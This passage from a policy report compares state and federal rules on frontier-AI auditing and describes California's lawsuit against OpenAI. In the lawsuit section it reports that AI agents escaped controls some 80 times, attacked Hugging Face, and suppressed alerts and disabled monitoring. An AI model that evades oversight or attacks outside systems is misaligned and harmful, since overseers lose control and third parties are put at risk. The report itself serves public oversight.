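An outside evaluator isn't on that list. Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR. The Illinois law wouldn't protect an employee in the same position just for talking to METR. Other employment laws might help. The safest course would be to tell the attorney general first, but few people would do that over an incomplete set of transcripts.

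The Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, should make this protection more useful. Developers will have to give their auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. A company that withholds a file the auditor needs will be breaking the law. A covered employee who has good reason to believe this has happened can report it to the state, and the company may not retaliate.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

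Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits. Each large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has published the required documents, followed its own safety framework and set up proper internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether a model is safe, so a company that follows a weak framework could still pass.

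The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It cannot make the payment depend on the result, and neither side can have "a financial interest in the other party", which the law does not define. Because Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic, but the rule would not stop it from auditing OpenAI. It is much less clear whether Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would count as a financial interest.

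The auditor's report must name everyone who worked on the audit, list "any conflicts of interest" and describe what information the auditor reviewed. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify what it removes, as far as secrecy allows. These grounds are much narrower than the "other non-public information" that OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove.

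The state has little more access than the public does. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The company only has to keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The attorney general could presumably try to get it through a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect that the redactions hid something.

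The law also sets no deadline for auditors to finish their reports. The 30 days start when the developer receives the report, so a company and a friendly auditor could keep an unfavorable one in draft for a long time.

### Two new laws in California

California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires any developer to undergo an audit.

The first, SB 813, creates an official status for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for this status. The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses.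 Those companies may pay the organization at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result of the assessment.

Each organisation will report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence. The law doesn't require it to publish its assessments. A developer has some reason to use one, because in a lawsuit over harm from the developer's AI system, the court can treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

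The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit an AI system's controls for compliance with state law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, the purpose is to have reliable auditors available in case California later makes such audits compulsory.

The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives each auditor a registration number and makes its qualifications and methods public, but not its clients, fees or conflicts of interest. The audit report goes to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it. But the report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's access, so the company's directors could learn what its staff had withheld.

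AB 1405 has the broadest rule on auditors' ties of any of these laws. It bars auditors from taking on a company if they have any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The rule could cover Accenture's joint business with Anthropic, and perhaps some of the friendships that METR has disclosed. But it would apply only if Accenture's or METR's work counted as an audit of compliance with California law, and most of METR's work probably doesn't.

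### The proposed federal licences

In July 2026 a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments so that developers don't face different rules in each state. It was still a proposal in mid-November.

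Under the bill, an independent organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety measures reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This is harder to judge, and more useful to know, than whether the company followed its own framework. The government would license competing organisations and could revoke the licences of those that did poor work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, calls the bill the most complete federal framework so far, but wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems early.

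CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill. If a federal law passes, Illinois' emergency management agency can accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own, provided the federal rules include audits at least as demanding.

### A job offer in the middle of an audit

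Suppose an auditor is halfway through a four-month audit when the developer offers her a research job with a large grant of shares. She didn't ask for the offer, but she is interested.

In Illinois, an auditor who is offered a job by the developer she is auditing could probably discuss the offer and stay on the audit. The ban on financial interests applies to the developer and the audit firm, and a job offer to one employee doesn't obviously give the firm an interest in the developer. But the offer is a conflict of interest on any ordinary reading, so the firm would have to list it in the report, and the developer would struggle to justify redacting it as a trade secret. Readers would learn about the offer as long as she told the firm.

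Under AB 1405, an auditor could not seek, negotiate or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. Receiving an unsolicited offer wouldn't be a violation, but replying to ask about the salary probably would be. She wouldn't have to tell the public about the offer, and she could start negotiating the day after leaving the audit.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor's employee from taking a job at the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped that rule, which outsiders could have checked far more easily than the final rule. The law protects the auditor's employees from retaliation for reporting misconduct, so one who overheard a colleague negotiating for a job at the company could tell the state.

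Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. The code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants requires an auditor who is discussing a job with the company she audits to tell her firm promptly and leave the audit until the talks end. This protects the audit better than the rule for everyone else, because the firm learns about the talks.

SB 813 has no rule on job offers, although the agency could include one in its criteria. A dash in the table for the FRONTIER Act means that neither Fathom nor CBS News describes the term.

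| Law | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Ties barred or disclosed | Job offer during the audit | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer | Financial interests barred; staff conflicts listed in the report | Not barred, but the report should disclose it | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The state considers how the organisation manages conflicts | No rule yet | The state's criteria, but no required publication of assessments |
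| California AB 1405, register due by 2029 | Not specified, so normally the audited company | Any tie likely to impair independence barred | Negotiating or accepting barred until she leaves the audit | The auditor's registration, but not its report |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | — | — | — | Developers' reports on their models and safety incidents |

Illinois requires disclosure of job offers to evaluators but doesn't forbid the talks that lead to them. California bans such talks without requiring disclosure. A law could easily include both the ban and the disclosure requirement. The METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic during the autumn assessment would have broken California's rule if the register had existed and the assessment had been a compliance audit. METR's disclosure was roughly what Illinois would require.

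Illinois also gives outsiders a way to check whether auditors later join the developer they audited. The published report should name the audit team, so anyone can look up where its members work a year later.

### California's lawsuit and the 80 incidents

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI made its announcement about its four assessors. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

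According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta's office also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has yet tested any of these allegations.

Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". His office says the number comes from OpenAI, which admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but didn't answer detailed questions about those occasions. The office also calls them "cyber incidents", which sounds worse than losing control, since an agent can escape its controls without attacking anybody. The total doesn't show how many incidents affected people outside the company. The alleged targets include government databases that hold sensitive health information and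 some of OpenAI's own systems.

By then OpenAI had disclosed a good deal. It announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July and published its technical report in August. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that on 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

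These disclosures don't account for all 80 incidents. Reuters found that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Anyone can now count the incidents OpenAI has described publicly and ask about the others. If OpenAI follows its September framework, it should be able to give at least a date and a one-line description for each of them.

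The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that he said every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working constructively with the attorney general.

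METR's independent report can't settle California's main complaint, that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, because METR had agreed not to examine them. Other laboratories may well have the same problem, but that doesn't explain why the state's questions went unanswered.

### What a court could bring out, and when

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and sent OpenAI a subpoena later that month, but the state says it got little in return. Its lawsuit now gives it stronger powers to demand documents, put written questions to the company and question employees under oath. If OpenAI refuses, a judge can order it to comply and penalise it for disobeying the order.

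This process could produce records that evaluators couldn't get. The state could ask for the logs of all 80 incidents, the date each manager learned of them, and the internal messages that OpenAI's assessors can't read. It could also question former employees, who might speak more freely under a legal order than in an informal conversation with an evaluator.

The public would wait much longer to see the evidence. Companies usually ask the judge for an order that keeps their secrets confidential, and documents the two sides exchange don't become public unless somebody files them with the court or uses them at trial. If the parties settle first, most of the evidence may stay private.

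Minnesota sued the main cigarette companies in August 1994, and the May 1998 settlement opened tens of millions of pages of internal documents to the public. If California's case took as long, outsiders would see OpenAI's records in about August 2030. The records would be useful to historians and people writing new laws, but they would come far too late for anyone deciding whether to trust a model released in 2027.

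California also wants the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those the state calls risky. A judge could order safer testing well before a final verdict if the state showed that the need was urgent. Such an order would give the state specific requirements to check, with penalties if OpenAI disobeyed.

### The Accord has no such force

No court can make the six signatories of the White House Accord keep their promises, because the Accord is neither a statute nor a court order. If one of them never hires an external auditor, nobody can sue it for breaking the Accord.

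A state or the FTC could, however, sue a signatory for deception if it falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls. California relies partly on the same principle in its case against OpenAI, comparing the company's public assurances with what allegedly happened. A company can avoid this risk by making no claims about the Accord.

State law can make voluntary promises binding. California requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and Illinois will from 2028. If Anthropic's framework promised METR access to the same systems as its own risk teams, the attorney general could seek a penalty if Anthropic then shut METR out. Anthropic could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Readers can judge how serious a developer is about embedded evaluators by checking whether its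 framework includes them.

### Objections about cost, secrecy and expertise

The agency that will run AB 1405's register estimated in 2025 that it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill. Auditors' fees are supposed to cover the cost. If only 50 auditors registered, even the lower estimate would mean a fee of $100,000 each per year, which could drive small nonprofits out of this work. With 1,000 auditors, the fee would be $5,000. The law applies to audits of all kinds of AI systems, so the number of auditors should be well above the few dozen organisations that test advanced models. A lower fee for nonprofits would still be sensible.

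Cost is a weaker objection to the Illinois audits, because they apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A $5 million audit would take less than 1% of that revenue. The low penalties are a bigger problem. A developer that skips its audit risks a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, so skipping it could be cheaper than complying. Bad publicity would probably deter most companies, but a fine based on revenue, like the EU's, would do so more reliably.

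Developers also worry that auditors and officials will leak their secrets. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read documents on company premises and forbid them to make copies or even take notes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms that test their defences. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from a larger market for audits, but companies do already share information in these ways. Forbidding copies also makes it hard for an auditor to prove later what a document contained.

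According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has argued that Illinois is requiring audits before there are qualified auditors or agreed methods. That objection would be strong if the auditors had to measure how dangerous a model is, but checking whether a company ran the tests it promised and published the results on time is much closer to ordinary auditing. The FRONTIER Act would be harder to carry out because its auditors would have to judge the risk itself.

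Governments may also lack the expertise to tell a good audit from a bad one. In Illinois the reports go to the attorney general and to an agency whose usual work is emergency management and homeland security. Brundage and colleagues see private auditors as a way to avoid relying entirely on governments' technical knowledge. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Joseph Miller, who heads the campaign group PauseAI UK, told CBS News that governments have to take the lead because companies probably won't act strongly enough without them.

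A body that checked auditors' work would need far fewer experts than a government that tested every model itself. It could repeat a small part of each audit, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Companies in Illinois can choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories once did, but the state has nobody repeat any of the audits.
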